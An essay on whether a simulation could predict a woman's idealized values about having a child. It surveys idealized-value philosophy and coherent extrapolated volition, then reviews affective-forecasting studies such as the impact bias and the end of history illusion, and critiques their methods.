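Answers that Ruth gives while her judgment is impaired should also count for less, provided that the evidence of impairment does not come from the answers themselves. That evidence could be a sleep diary or a memory test, but not the argument that no healthy woman would give up her freedom so cheerfully. The need for independent evidence makes it hard to apply Harman's condition that the later self be no worse at judging value. When someone's memory and reasoning are intact, calling her a worse judge of value may just be disagreeing with her. Even exhaustion raises a difficulty, because if Ruth is tired most days for five years, the answers she gives when rested reflect a state she is seldom in as a parent.

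Researchers can recognize a mother's attachment to her child without a theory of value, but if they discarded every answer it influenced, they would lose much of what parenthood taught Ruth to care about. Harman's argument supports a narrower rule, that researchers should not treat gladness that comes from loving a child as evidence that having the child was the better choice. They could ask Ruth whether she is glad she had her daughter and, separately, what she would advise a woman in her earlier position to do. Harman's young mother could say that she is glad and still advise waiting. The same two questions would help when people are attached to who they have become, though Ruth's advice would still rest partly on guesses about the life she would have had without her daughter.

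Adaptation to narrowed options is the hardest to filter out. Researchers could sometimes restore an option and see whether the person's values change. If Ruth got two free evenings a week and soon reported that independence mattered a great deal to her, her earlier answer would look more like sour grapes. Researchers could run this test without deciding what she ought to value, but they couldn't run it when the option is permanently gone, as it was for the clown.

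In those cases somebody has to judge whether the person's options narrowed, and that depends on which options matter. Howard thinks the clown's father must admit that he narrowed his son's options, since that was the point of the injury, while Stevie's mother can reasonably deny that deafness would narrow Stevie's. Parenthood closes some possibilities and opens others. A researcher who counts Ruth's lost evenings as a narrowing, but not the family a childless woman never had, is relying on a view about which life is better.

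Researchers also have to choose their filters before they compare Ruth's answer with the simulation's, or they could explain away any mismatch. Wherever possible, they should correct the problem and ask Ruth again, because her new answer is still evidence from a real person. If they instead work out what she would say with every error removed and every option open, they are extrapolating her values themselves, and the test only compares one extrapolation with another.

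## The view that idealized values set the standard

Some philosophers hold that what is valuable for Ruth depends on what she would value with every error removed, under specified ideal conditions such as full information and time to reflect. On this view, the 3 she gives as a tired parent may be evidence of what she would value then, but it doesn't set the standard.

In the strict form of this view, independence is valuable for Ruth *because* she would value it under those conditions, so there is no separate fact about its value that ideal Ruth could get wrong. Someone might instead think that independence has a value of its own, which a well-informed person is good at noticing. Ideal Ruth's judgment would then be reliable but could still be mistaken.

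This view allows people to be wrong about what is good for them, without assuming that values exist independently of anyone's attitudes. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who is desperate to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants would not benefit her. Conversely, a person who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it even though they would love it. In both cases, what the person would want if she knew more seems a better guide than what she wants now. A drawback is that if someone's strongest desire after ideal reflection were still to eat bricks, then eating bricks would be valuable for that person.

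### A fully informed adviser

Asking what a person's fully informed self would want for herself can miss things the person has reason to do. A post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author gives the example of someone who wants to see a movie and so has reason to look up the showtimes. Her fully informed self already knows them, so she doesn't want to look them up.

The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by turning the informed self into an adviser. Ruth's adviser is Ruth with full and vivid knowledge of her own psychology and circumstances, and without errors of reasoning. On his view, what is good for Ruth is what this adviser, considering Ruth's actual situation, would want her to want.

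A simulation could easily get this wrong. Suppose the adviser, who never tires and has no child to look after, rates her own independence at 6. She might still think that Ruth, who will have a child at home for another thirteen years, would do better to rate hers at 4. A program that imitated the adviser and reported the 6 would give the adviser's rating for herself instead of the one she recommends for Ruth.

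Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds that the adviser cannot want Ruth to want something that it would be irrational for her to want, and that there must be some particular way Ruth could rationally come to want it. The adviser's reasonable wants for Ruth are therefore limited by what the adviser could reliably tell her. If Paul is right that nobody can convey what parenthood is like, that limit may be severe, even though the adviser knows exactly what it is like.

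### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known application of this idea to AI is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. It starts from a case in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and handing him box A doesn't help him.

Yudkowsky extends this from a single fact to a person's whole outlook. He asks what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. In his proposal, an AI would act on humanity's extrapolated wishes where they agree. crazy88 and a co-author point out that the AI might first have to work out at least some of what individuals would want.

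The procedure would have an AI use a model of a person to estimate what her opinions would be if she were given more knowledge, a year to think, and fifty years of growing up. Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far to trust the result. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how far the person contradicts herself, as when she would not want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. It is short if she would agree as soon as she heard the explanation and long if she would find it incomprehensible.

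When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky also gives an extrapolated warning more weight than an extrapolated instruction. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand, that might justify protecting existing cheesecake but not filling everyone's life with it.

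He allows people much less freedom to extrapolate for one another. A helpful friend should extrapolate only as far as the other person would readily agree, because human extrapolation is unreliable and people are too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. A counselor whose software gave Ruth's idealized score as 6 could tell her so, but if Ruth heard the reasoning and still disagreed, the counselor should not press her further.

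### Why Ruth's later answer settles so little

Suppose a simulation gives 6 as Ruth's idealized score, and five years after the birth Ruth answers 3. On the idealizing view, the simulation could still be right, because Ruth may be tired, misinformed or under pressure, and she has lived only one of the two lives. The simulation estimates what she would value without those handicaps. Similarly, a runner's slow time in the mud does not refute an estimate of how fast she would run on a dry track.

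Ruth's later reaction may differ from her idealized choice. She may be glad of whichever life she gets, even if a fully informed Ruth would prefer one of them. Fred's case is simpler because his reaction agrees with what he would have chosen if he had known better. He opens box A, finds it empty and wishes he had chosen box B.

People who only want to correct Ruth's later answer need some evidence that something has distorted it. Those who hold the idealizing view can set her answer aside without such evidence, because no real person ever meets the ideal conditions. But they could explain away every mismatch this way even if a program produced the idealized scores at random, so explaining a mismatch away is no evidence that a simulation is any good.

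A match doesn't prove the simulation right either. If it outputs 3 and Ruth answers 3, the simulation may only have learned to answer as a tired parent would.

Asking Ruth in advance whether the result sounds right is not a reliable check. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome before the AI acted. Such a judge might prevent a disaster, but might also veto a shocking improvement.

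### Could anyone have lived all the lives?

Defining idealized values by what an adviser would want is useful only if such an adviser could exist. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. He assumes, much as Paul does, that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and adds that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. In one of his examples, an adviser cannot compare all of Ruth's possible first kisses by experiencing them in turn, because after the first one the adviser has already been kissed.

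The same difficulty affects Ruth's choice. Suppose the adviser lives the possible lives one after another and keeps her memories. If she raises a daughter and then starts the childless life, she will miss her daughter, so she learns what childlessness is like for a bereaved mother, which is not what Ruth wants to know. If she lives them in the other order, she becomes a mother after enjoying decades of freedom that Ruth will not have had.

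Sobel therefore considers an adviser who forgets each life before she begins the next and recovers all the memories at the end. But remembering a life all at once may be very different from having lived it. The adviser's final outlook, which comes from every life she has led, may also be so far from the outlook she had in any one of them that she can no longer judge that life properly. The process might even drive her insane. Stipulating that she stays sane may not help, because anyone who could stay sane through it might be too unlike Ruth to speak for her.

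crazy88 and the co-author describe two more of Sobel's objections. Ruth's outlook changes over time, so the informed version of Ruth at thirty-two may give different advice from the informed version of Ruth at fifty, and it would be arbitrary to pick one of them. And an adviser used to perfection may see ordinary Ruth as people might see themselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead. That conclusion might reflect only the contrast between them and not how good Ruth's life is.

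Don Loeb reached similar conclusions in 1995 on more practical grounds, which the writer gwern summarizes in *Against utilitarianism*. Loeb argued that it would take lifetimes to learn enough, and that judgments about a life could keep changing as more information came in. If the adviser knew only the science of Ruth's time, what was good for Ruth would depend, implausibly, on when she was born.

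Gwern replies that many of these problems are human weaknesses, which a sufficiently powerful mind need not share. Gwern also thinks Sobel's argument requires an adviser who never errs, a requirement no method of judging could meet. This seems right when the options differ greatly in value. An imperfect adviser can still tell that a day with a good book is better than a day of being beaten up. But Ruth's two lives are closer in value, so small errors might determine which one the adviser prefers.

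Another reply is to require less of the adviser. Norlin notes that these arguments work against *full* information, meaning everything to be known about the options. They might not apply to an adviser who knew only as much as Ruth could know. Anton Tupa, in a 2006 dissertation that gwern discusses, doubts that the adviser has to live the lives, because knowing what a life is like may not be an important part of evaluating it. The mystery box gave some support to a similar idea, but people there could rely on the verdicts of those who had opened it, while the adviser has only her own.

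crazy88 and the co-author prefer to do without a single adviser. They adapt an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and imagine a parliament of simulated Ruths who have developed along different paths and who vote and trade with one another. No member has to live more than one life or lose her memory. But as the two writers admit, no member can then compare her own life with all the others, and if most of the paths led to madness, picking members at random would produce a vote by the mad.

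Ruth's choice raises a more ordinary problem. Suppose the parliament has fifty members with children and fifty without, and each is glad of her own life, as we would expect from Harman and Howard. If they vote on whether Ruth should have a child, the result may be a tie. Adding ten mothers would break the tie, but the result would then only reflect how the members were chosen.

Crazy88 and the co-author also defend their view by treating extrapolation as a technique for finding out what a person values, accurately enough for practical purposes, while Railton was trying to define what is good for her. Unlike a definition, which has to give a plausible answer in every case, a technique may sometimes be wrong. But they still have to specify what the technique estimates. If ideal Ruth's verdict is what makes something valuable for Ruth, then a flawed procedure can only be wrong about what a better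 procedure would have produced. If something else makes it valuable, then idealized values are no longer the standard.

### Why should Ruth obey her?

Even a flawless adviser might have no authority over the person she advises. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about. In an example from Norlin's review, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to grasp how much this hurts them, but if the woman herself lacks empathy, she may not be moved by what the adviser wants for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them loves it.

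Ruth could make a similar complaint. An adviser who has been a mother may want Ruth to have a child partly because she loves the child she remembers. By Harman's argument, Ruth has no grounds to share that preference yet. Giving the adviser more information doesn't solve this problem, because she may have come to love the child while acquiring it.

Rosati also doubts that one adviser could appreciate very different lives. A person doesn't need different tastes to try licorice ice cream than to try peach. But a person choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is puzzling, not that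 she is impossible.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answers part of the complaint about authority. Rosati claims that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, and so cannot properly address questions about what kind of person to become. Beaulieu suggests counting her personal ideals among those motives. If Ruth already wishes she were more patient, advice from a more patient Ruth is hardly advice from a stranger. Coherent extrapolated volition makes a similar provision by referring to the people we wish we were.

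Sobel also thinks people are less alienated from their better-informed selves than Rosati fears. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange for them to refuse the advice because it might give them a new desire. These replies work when the adviser has traits Ruth would welcome or tastes she can imagine acquiring. They are weaker if the adviser has come to care about something Ruth still finds repellent after hearing the explanation.

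### Enoch's watch

It is not obvious why anyone should idealize. *Why Idealize?*, a 2005 article by the philosopher David Enoch, compares idealizing a person to looking after a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, any reading would be correct, and there would be no such reason to charge the battery.

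If Ruth's attitudes make things valuable for her, she seems to be like the second watch. Discounting the 3 she gave when tired and asking her again after a good night's sleep is like charging the watch's battery. People have a reason to do this if they think there is an independent truth that tired people tend to miss. But the idealizing view was supposed to work without such a truth, so it is unclear what is wrong with the 3.

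Enoch thinks the view faces a dilemma. Someone who believes that desires create value has a natural reason to count people's actual desires, but doing so gives absurd results, for instance when a man wants to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin. Idealizing desires gives more sensible results, but that alone does not justify it, because many theories could be constructed to do the same.

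The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that people who are unsure about an option already try to imagine it more fully. Enoch answers that they do this because they implicitly believe in an independent truth about what is good and hope to track it. He concedes that theorists who openly aim to revise ordinary thinking about value are in a better position.

Sobel accepts that the idealizer is trying to get something right, but says that this is what the option would be like, which is not itself a fact about value. For example, in a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best, the organizers clean her palate between flavors, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first sample. These steps help her taste what each flavor is really like, and the organizers can take them without knowing which flavor she ought to prefer.

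A desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for something else. If Ruth wants a child because she imagines reading on the sofa while the baby sleeps, her desire is partly for a life she can't have. Sobel therefore has a reason to give ideal Ruth accurate information without assuming what she should conclude from it. He also doubts Enoch's suspicion that idealizers rig their theories to get the answers they want, since few people trying to do that would choose an adviser whose opinions are so hard to discover.

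This is a good answer for ice cream, because tasting a flavor leaves the taster's preferences much as they were. Five years of parenthood can change both what Ruth knows and what she wants, and her new preference may be a response to knowing more accurately what parenthood is like or a side effect of gaining that knowledge. Sobel grants that an idealization loses its rationale to the extent that it cannot accurately forecast what each option would be like. He argued in 1994 that nobody could make such a forecast for all of a person's possible lives, and his 2009 article does not try to solve that problem. Enoch was not persuaded and published a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

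### Choosing among ideals

Sobel's answer also justifies only one kind of improvement, knowing what both lives are like. It doesn't explain why ideal Ruth should be calm, generous or consistent, or in what order she should learn things. Joe Carlsmith, who had long regarded the idealizing view as a best guess, argues that these details can change the result and that the facts don't determine how to settle them.

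Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too, and wonders whether his ideal self should read it. The novel looks like brainwashing to him now, but if he read it, he would think it had helped him see clearly. Full information would seem to include the novel, but the altruist already knows how reading it would change him, and he can't tell from that whether the change would be an improvement.

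The order of Ruth's experiences may also matter. If she spends years reflecting on independence and then lives as a parent, she may end up with different values than if she did the reverse, even if she eventually has the same information. Information also doesn't settle conflicts between values. If Ruth's general principles support one life and her strong feelings about particular cases support the other, somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each.

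If Ruth chooses the procedure herself, she may be unsure whether to trust a month alone or a month of talking to other mothers, and her answer may depend on what she has just read. Treating her present choice of procedure as final would also make it the only judgment of hers that could never be mistaken. Letting her *idealized* self choose is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. It also isn't enough that a procedure produces someone who approves of it, because successful brainwashing does that too.

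A more cautious method would improve Ruth in small steps, each of which she approves in advance. That would protect her from some sudden conversions, but many small steps can still add up to a large change, and somebody has to decide their order and when to stop. Carlsmith finds no natural stopping point. If the ideal is what ten copies of a person would conclude after a thousand years of thought, one can ask why it isn't what a hundred copies would conclude after a billion years.

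In an extreme case, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its favorite world consists of light bouncing between tiny flowing mirrors, and it cannot explain the appeal to anyone with a human brain. It thinks choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. It may have seen something precious, or it may have become an alien whose tastes have nothing to do with the person it started from. Carlsmith is not sure there is a fact that settles which.

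One response is to hope that reasonable procedures converge. Even if they don't fully, they may agree on a lot. Very few people's idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, and some men are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly where baldness begins. Yudkowsky thought there might be several stable endpoints, each best by its own criterion, and was content with any of them as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. That may be sensible in practice, but it requires a separate standard for what counts as "nice".

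Carlsmith allows for partial agreement but concludes that people have to choose part of the answer. They can treat their idealized selves as advisers and decide how far to trust each one. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, and Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self's values. No further standard determines whether such a choice is correct, so it may seem arbitrary, and Carlsmith admits to having no worked-out account of why it wouldn't be.

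### What a simulation could be right about

If Carlsmith is right, "Ruth's idealized score" may not refer to a single number. The table lists four procedures that a thoughtful person might defend, with an invented result for each.

| Procedure | Ruth's score for independence |
|---|---|
| Full information, then a month of reflection alone | 6 |
| Five simulated years as a parent, then full information | 4 |
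| A vote among Ruths who have led different lives | 5 |
| Full information for a Ruth as patient and generous as she wishes she were | 4 |

A simulation that gives 6 is right about the first procedure and wrong about the others. A second simulation that gives 4 may be just as accurate, so their disagreement does not show that either is faulty. A simulation that gives 1 is a more serious failure, because it is wrong whichever of the four procedures we choose.

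Once someone has specified a procedure in enough detail, what it would produce may be a matter of fact. Yudkowsky wanted to set up the problem so that estimating the answer would be "a question of simple fact". But the procedure may not always produce the same score. If the month of reflection leads to a 6 seven times out of ten and a 3 otherwise, depending on which memories come to mind, a simulation should report those odds and not just a 6.

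Nobody can carry out the procedure on the real Ruth to see what happens. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, contrast coherent extrapolated volition with factual accuracy and competence, which people can already check against something other than human preferences. They would rather train AI toward goals like these, along with honesty and lawfulness, than toward a guess at humanity's final values. Their proposal leaves open many decisions in which neither side has the facts wrong, including Ruth's.

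Comparing the results of several procedures would at least show how much depends on the choice of procedure. If all of them put Ruth's score between 5 and 6, her choice would matter less, unless the agreement came from a flaw in their shared model of her. If the scores ranged from 2 to 6, Ruth would still have to decide which simulated version of herself to listen to, even though a better simulator could estimate each score more accurately.

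## Whether people can foresee their own later feelings and values

Ruth suspects that she would resent losing her free evenings, which is a guess about her feelings. She also forecasts that she will rate her independence at 4 when the child is five, which is a guess about her values. If people were good at both kinds of guess, we would have little need to simulate Ruth, because she could tell us what she will care about. Psychologists have tested forecasts of feelings for decades but have studied forecasts of values much less.

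### Forecasters and experiencers

In most studies of affective forecasts, forecasters predict how they will feel at a stated time after an event, and experiencers, who have been through the event, report how they feel. Researchers treat the gap between the average prediction and the average report as the error.

Researchers can compare people's predictions with the same people's later reports (a within-person study) or with reports from others who have already had the experience (a between-group study). Between-group studies are much quicker, but researchers have to assume that the forecasters would have reacted as the experiencers did, and self-selection can distort the results. If childless women predict that parenthood would make them miserable and mothers report being content, the childless women may be mistaken, or they may be right about themselves and have avoided parenthood for that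 reason.

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) used both designs in six studies with more than a thousand participants. In the break-up study, 532 psychology students rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. Those who had never been through a break-up predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and the researchers compared their predictions with the ratings of students who had recently been through one. Students without a partner also predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship.

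For the tenure study, the researchers wrote to 97 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin and 123 former assistant professors whom the university had considered for tenure in the previous ten years. Of these, 33 current and 67 former assistant professors sent back complete answers.

| Event | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness | People reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up, within two months | 3.89 | 5.42 | 36 |
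| New relationship, within six months | 5.79 | 5.91 | 57 |
| Tenure denied, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 | 7 |
| Tenure denied, next five years | 4.97 | 5.23 | 13 |
| Tenure granted, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 | 25 |
| Tenure granted, next five years | 5.65 | 5.82 | 22 |

People were badly wrong about how they would feel after a break-up and in the first five years after a tenure decision, but nearly right about new relationships and about how they would feel more than five years after the decision, whichever way it went. The evidence about being denied tenure is thin, because only seven people who had been turned down in the previous five years replied. Gilbert and colleagues found no significant difference in happiness between people who got tenure and people who did not, but they warn that the groups were too small to rule one out.

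They also point out that self-selection could explain some of the errors. Students who had never been through a break-up may have tried harder to keep their partners because rejection hurts them more than others. The assistant professors who most dreaded being turned down may have worked hardest to avoid it, so that those who were turned down were the ones who minded least. And students who predicted misery may have imagined someone leaving them, while some of the students who had been through a break-up had ended the relationship themselves.

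The researchers therefore ran a within-person study of an event no participant could control. They stopped 57 people leaving a polling station during the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate had predicted their happiness a month after a defeat would be 4.07, but they reported 5.33, slightly higher than before the election. Self-selection can't explain that gap, although failing to reach more than half of the voters again might have affected it.

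### Why people expect too much of an event

One explanation is focalism, the tendency to think about a future event without considering what else will be going on. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, tested this with college football fans. About two months before a big game, 27 fans predicted how happy they would be on the days after a win and after a loss. Some had first filled in a "diary" for a day shortly after the game, estimating how many hours they would spend on activities such as classes, meals and seeing friends.

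The team won. Fans who had not filled in the diary had predicted being 1.43 points above their usual happiness the next day, on a nine-point scale, but they were 0.14 points below it. Fans who had filled it in had predicted a rise of only 0.08 points and were 0.54 points below their usual happiness. The diary brought predictions closer to what happened, as focalism implies, but with so few fans, the usual test of whether it reduced the error was not significant (p = 0.10). A more specific test was significant for the pattern the researchers had predicted.

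In a separate survey, Wilson and colleagues asked fans on Mondays and Tuesdays what they had been thinking about that day. Only 3 of their 283 answers mentioned Saturday's game.

Focalism should affect predictions about good and bad events alike. But Gilbert and colleagues found larger errors about bad events, and proposed a second cause, which they call immune neglect. People rationalize their disappointments and find excuses for their failures, mostly without noticing, so they leave out this coping when they imagine a future disappointment.

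To test this, the researchers had 91 women apply for a $25 job by answering questions over a microphone. Half believed that one business student would decide whether to hire them, based on questions that had little to do with the job. The others believed that three students would hear answers to relevant questions and reject an applicant only if all three independently agreed. Everyone was rejected, and a rejection by one poorly informed student is much easier to explain away.

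About half of the women had predicted how they would feel. They expected that ten minutes after a rejection, their happiness would be about two points below its starting level on a ten-point scale, whether a panel or a single student had made the decision. It was actually 1.26 points lower after the panel's decision and no lower after the single student's, although the two groups had felt about the same immediately after the news. The direct comparisons support immune neglect, but the overall test of whether the gap between prediction and experience depended on both the time and the kind of rejection was not significant (p = 0.18).

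The election study suggests that coping might involve people's opinions as well as their moods. Before the vote, supporters of the losing candidate rated the winner, George W. Bush, at 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor and expected to give him the same rating if he won. A month later, before he had taken office, they gave him 3.60. They had failed to foresee the change in their opinion of him as well as the change in their feelings.

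Wilson and Gilbert add that people work harder to rationalize a choice they can't undo. Shoppers may end up happier with a sweater from a store that doesn't accept returns, even though they prefer stores that allow them. Having a child is much harder to undo, so Ruth may be especially likely to underestimate how well she will come to terms with the outcome.

### Asking one question and scoring another

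Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* that part of the impact bias comes from the way researchers ask about feelings. Typically, forecasters imagine an event and predict how they will feel "in general" some time afterwards. When that time comes, the researchers ask how they feel in general and don't mention the event. The paper argues that many forecasters take the first question to be about the event itself, so they predict their feelings about the event but later report their feelings in general.

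In the main test, 394 students who preferred one of the two candidates in the 2008 US presidential election predicted how they would feel if Barack Obama won. Some predicted how happy they would be in general, and others how happy they would be about his victory. The wording made almost no difference. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted an average of 3.01 out of 9 for their general happiness and 3.06 for their happiness about Obama's victory.

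After the election, however, the wording mattered a great deal. McCain supporters who rated their happiness in general were 1.44 standard deviations happier than they had predicted, while those who rated their happiness about Obama's victory were almost exactly as unhappy as they had predicted. Obama supporters overestimated their general happiness by about half a standard deviation but slightly underestimated their happiness about the result.

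Students who had predicted greater happiness also tended to report greater happiness later. The correlation was 0.89 when the later question was about the election and 0.30 when it was about happiness in general. The higher figure covers supporters of both candidates, so it is less impressive than it looks. Anyone who knew only which candidate a student supported could have guessed roughly how that student would feel about the result.

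Levine and colleagues then asked another 200 students to imagine that their candidate had won the next election, predict their happiness, and say how they had understood the question. Of those who had predicted their happiness in general, 75% said they had taken the question to mean how they would feel when they thought about the result, not for most of the day. In a further study, students predicted how happy they would be in general during the week after a disappointing exam grade. Some first answered a separate question about how they would feel about the grade, which made it clear that the general question meant something else. They predicted a general happiness of 5.14 out of 9, compared with 4.33 among students who had not been asked about the grade first.

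Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They objected mostly to a meta-analysis in Levine and colleagues' article. They said it left out many studies that contradicted the article's argument, misclassified others, miscoded some, and pooled conditions that researchers had designed to have opposite effects. They also suggested that the extra questions about the exam had worked by reducing focalism.

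Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the extra questions mentioned only the grade, and that students who answered them expected to think about it as much as the others did. They also compared the two sides' estimates of how much people overestimate on average. For studies that asked about the event itself after a delay, Levine and colleagues' figure was 0.37 standard deviations and Wilson and Gilbert's was 0.53. For studies that asked about the event immediately, the figures were about zero and 0.50. Levine and colleagues calculate that, by either set of figures, people overestimate more when the later question is general and comes after a delay.

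One disagreement was about what counts as a delay. In an experiment that Levine and colleagues ran for their response, forecasters read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad reading the whole article would make them feel. Their predictions averaged 4.92 out of 9. People who rated their feelings immediately after finishing the article averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. But those who first answered a few questions about the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. Wilson and Gilbert would say that people are still thinking about such a story two minutes after reading it, so the forecasters overestimated how bad it would feel. Levine and colleagues would say that the video had distracted the readers. On either interpretation, the forecasters did not anticipate how quickly the feeling would fade.

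Researchers still disagree about how well people predict the intensity of a feeling while the event is on their minds. In a research summary on Grantome, Lench and Levine describe preliminary findings that people overestimate how often and how long they will react but are far more accurate about how strongly. But a review by Coleman (2022), in *Affective forecasting*, lists overestimates of both intensity and duration as established errors. Levine's experiments provide good evidence that question wording inflates the bias, but clarifying the question did not eliminate it.

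Ruth may predict quite well how she will feel on an evening when she wants to go out and can't. She is more likely to be wrong about how many evenings will be like that and how much they will affect the rest of her week.

### What people get right

People are usually right about whether an event will feel good or bad. Wilson and Gilbert note that people know a root beer will be more pleasant than a root canal. Coleman describes a study in which kidney patients correctly expected a transplant to improve their quality of life but overestimated how much. They predicted a gain of about 25 points out of 100 after a year, and later rated the gain at 15 points.

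Predicting the right direction may be enough for deciding about a transplant. It doesn't help Ruth much, because she expects parenthood to be good in some ways and bad in others and needs to know how they will balance.

People may also mispredict how they would feel in a condition they have already experienced. In another study that Coleman describes, people on dialysis rated their mood at 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2, and healthy people rated theirs at 0.8. Healthy people predicted that their mood on dialysis would be −0.4. The patients overestimated how good they would feel if they were healthy, predicting 1.2, although most of them had presumably been healthy once.

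Average error is also a poor measure of how well forecasts distinguish one person from another. If everyone underestimated their later happiness by exactly two points, the average error would be large, but the forecasts would rank people perfectly. In practice, they rank people poorly. In a meta-analysis cited by Levine and colleagues, Mathieu and Gosling found an average correlation of 0.28 between predicted and later feelings across 16 studies. In a simple statistical model, forecasts with that correlation would account for about 8% of the variation in how people later felt.

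### Projecting present tastes

Forecasters sometimes expect too little change rather than too much. Shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week, and people who have just injected heroin underestimate how much they will crave it when they have none. Economists call this projection bias, which Coleman defines as exaggerating how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones.

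A simple formula captures the idea:

forecast = α × present rating + (1 − α) × later rating

Here α is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the strength of the bias. If α is 0, the forecast is correct, and if α is 1, the person predicts no change. Ruth rates independence 5 now and will later rate it 3, so an α of one half would produce her forecast of 4. She correctly predicts that her rating will fall but underestimates the drop.

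Projection bias is closer than the impact bias to a mistake about values, because it concerns what people will want. But cravings come and go within hours, and it is still an open question whether people make the same mistake about priorities that shift over years.

### The end of history illusion

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) claims that people underestimate how much they will change. In its studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, participants of all ages believed they had changed a good deal over the past ten years but expected to change much less over the next ten. Most participants were visitors to the website of a French television program about happiness, and about four in five were women.

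In the study of basic values, 2,717 people rated how important each of Schwartz's ten values was to them. The researchers say they randomly assigned each person to one of two groups. Predictors rated the values again as they thought they would in ten years, and reporters rated them as they thought they would have ten years earlier. For each person, the researchers averaged the absolute differences between the two ratings across the ten values.

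They then compared predictors of one age with reporters ten years older. For example, they compared the change that 18-year-olds expected by age 28 with the change that 28-year-olds remembered since age 18. Both groups were describing the same decade of life, but the predictors expected less change than the reporters remembered. The gap narrowed with age but remained among the oldest participants.

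A table in this study's supplementary material lists exactly the same number of reporters and predictors at every age from 28 to 58, which would be very unlikely under random assignment. It also lists about 3,000 reporters in that age range alone, more than the stated total. The same people may have answered in both roles, or the table may contain a mistake.

A more basic limitation is that nobody followed the predictors for ten years to see how much they changed. The researchers relied instead on the reporters' memories of how much they had changed, and checked those memories against longitudinal data for only one of their measures.

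| Measure | Participants | Check against people followed over time |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 7,519 | Yes, using a different sample and questionnaire |
| Basic values | 2,717 | No |
| Preferences, such as favorite food and best friend | 7,130 | No |
| Price people would pay for a concert | 170 | No |

For the personality check, the researchers used data from 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means complete agreement, the Americans' two tests scored 0.52, the reporters' present and remembered personalities 0.51, and the predictors' present and expected personalities 0.65. The reporters therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change, while the predictors expected too little.

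That comparison is suggestive, but the two questionnaires were different. People's answers also vary somewhat from one occasion to the next even when the people themselves haven't changed, and this would have lowered the agreement between two tests taken ten years apart. The reporters gave both answers in one sitting. If real change was smaller than the two tests suggested, the reporters may have exaggerated how much they had changed.

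There is no such check for values. Jarrett (2013) makes this complaint in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* and also doubts the evidence from concert tickets. On average, people would pay $129 to see their current favorite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favorite band from ten years ago perform now. Quoidbach and colleagues take this as a sign that people overestimate how long their tastes will last. But a fan of the older band may have seen it many times since, or disliked its later albums, and nobody could know yet whether the same will be true of a current favorite.

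### Ellenberg's objection

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different problem, which would remain even if everyone's memory were perfect. Suppose Ruth rates tradition at 3 today and thinks she is equally likely to rate it at 1 or 5 in ten years. If she has to name one number, 3 is a sensible choice because it is the average. Quoidbach and colleagues would record her as predicting no change, even though she is certain that her rating will move by two points. Ten years later, she will correctly report that it did.

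In symbols, let x be her present rating, X her later rating, and E the average over everything that might happen. Then

|E(X) − x| ≤ E|X − x|

The left side is the size of the change in her best single guess, and the right side is the average size of the change she should expect. They are equal only if she is sure of the direction of any change. A group of people who understood their own futures perfectly well could therefore predict less change than they later reported. Ellenberg called this "a somewhat subtle mistake, but a bad mistake", and a statistician agreed when *The Psychologist* magazine asked for a second opinion (*Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion*, 2013).

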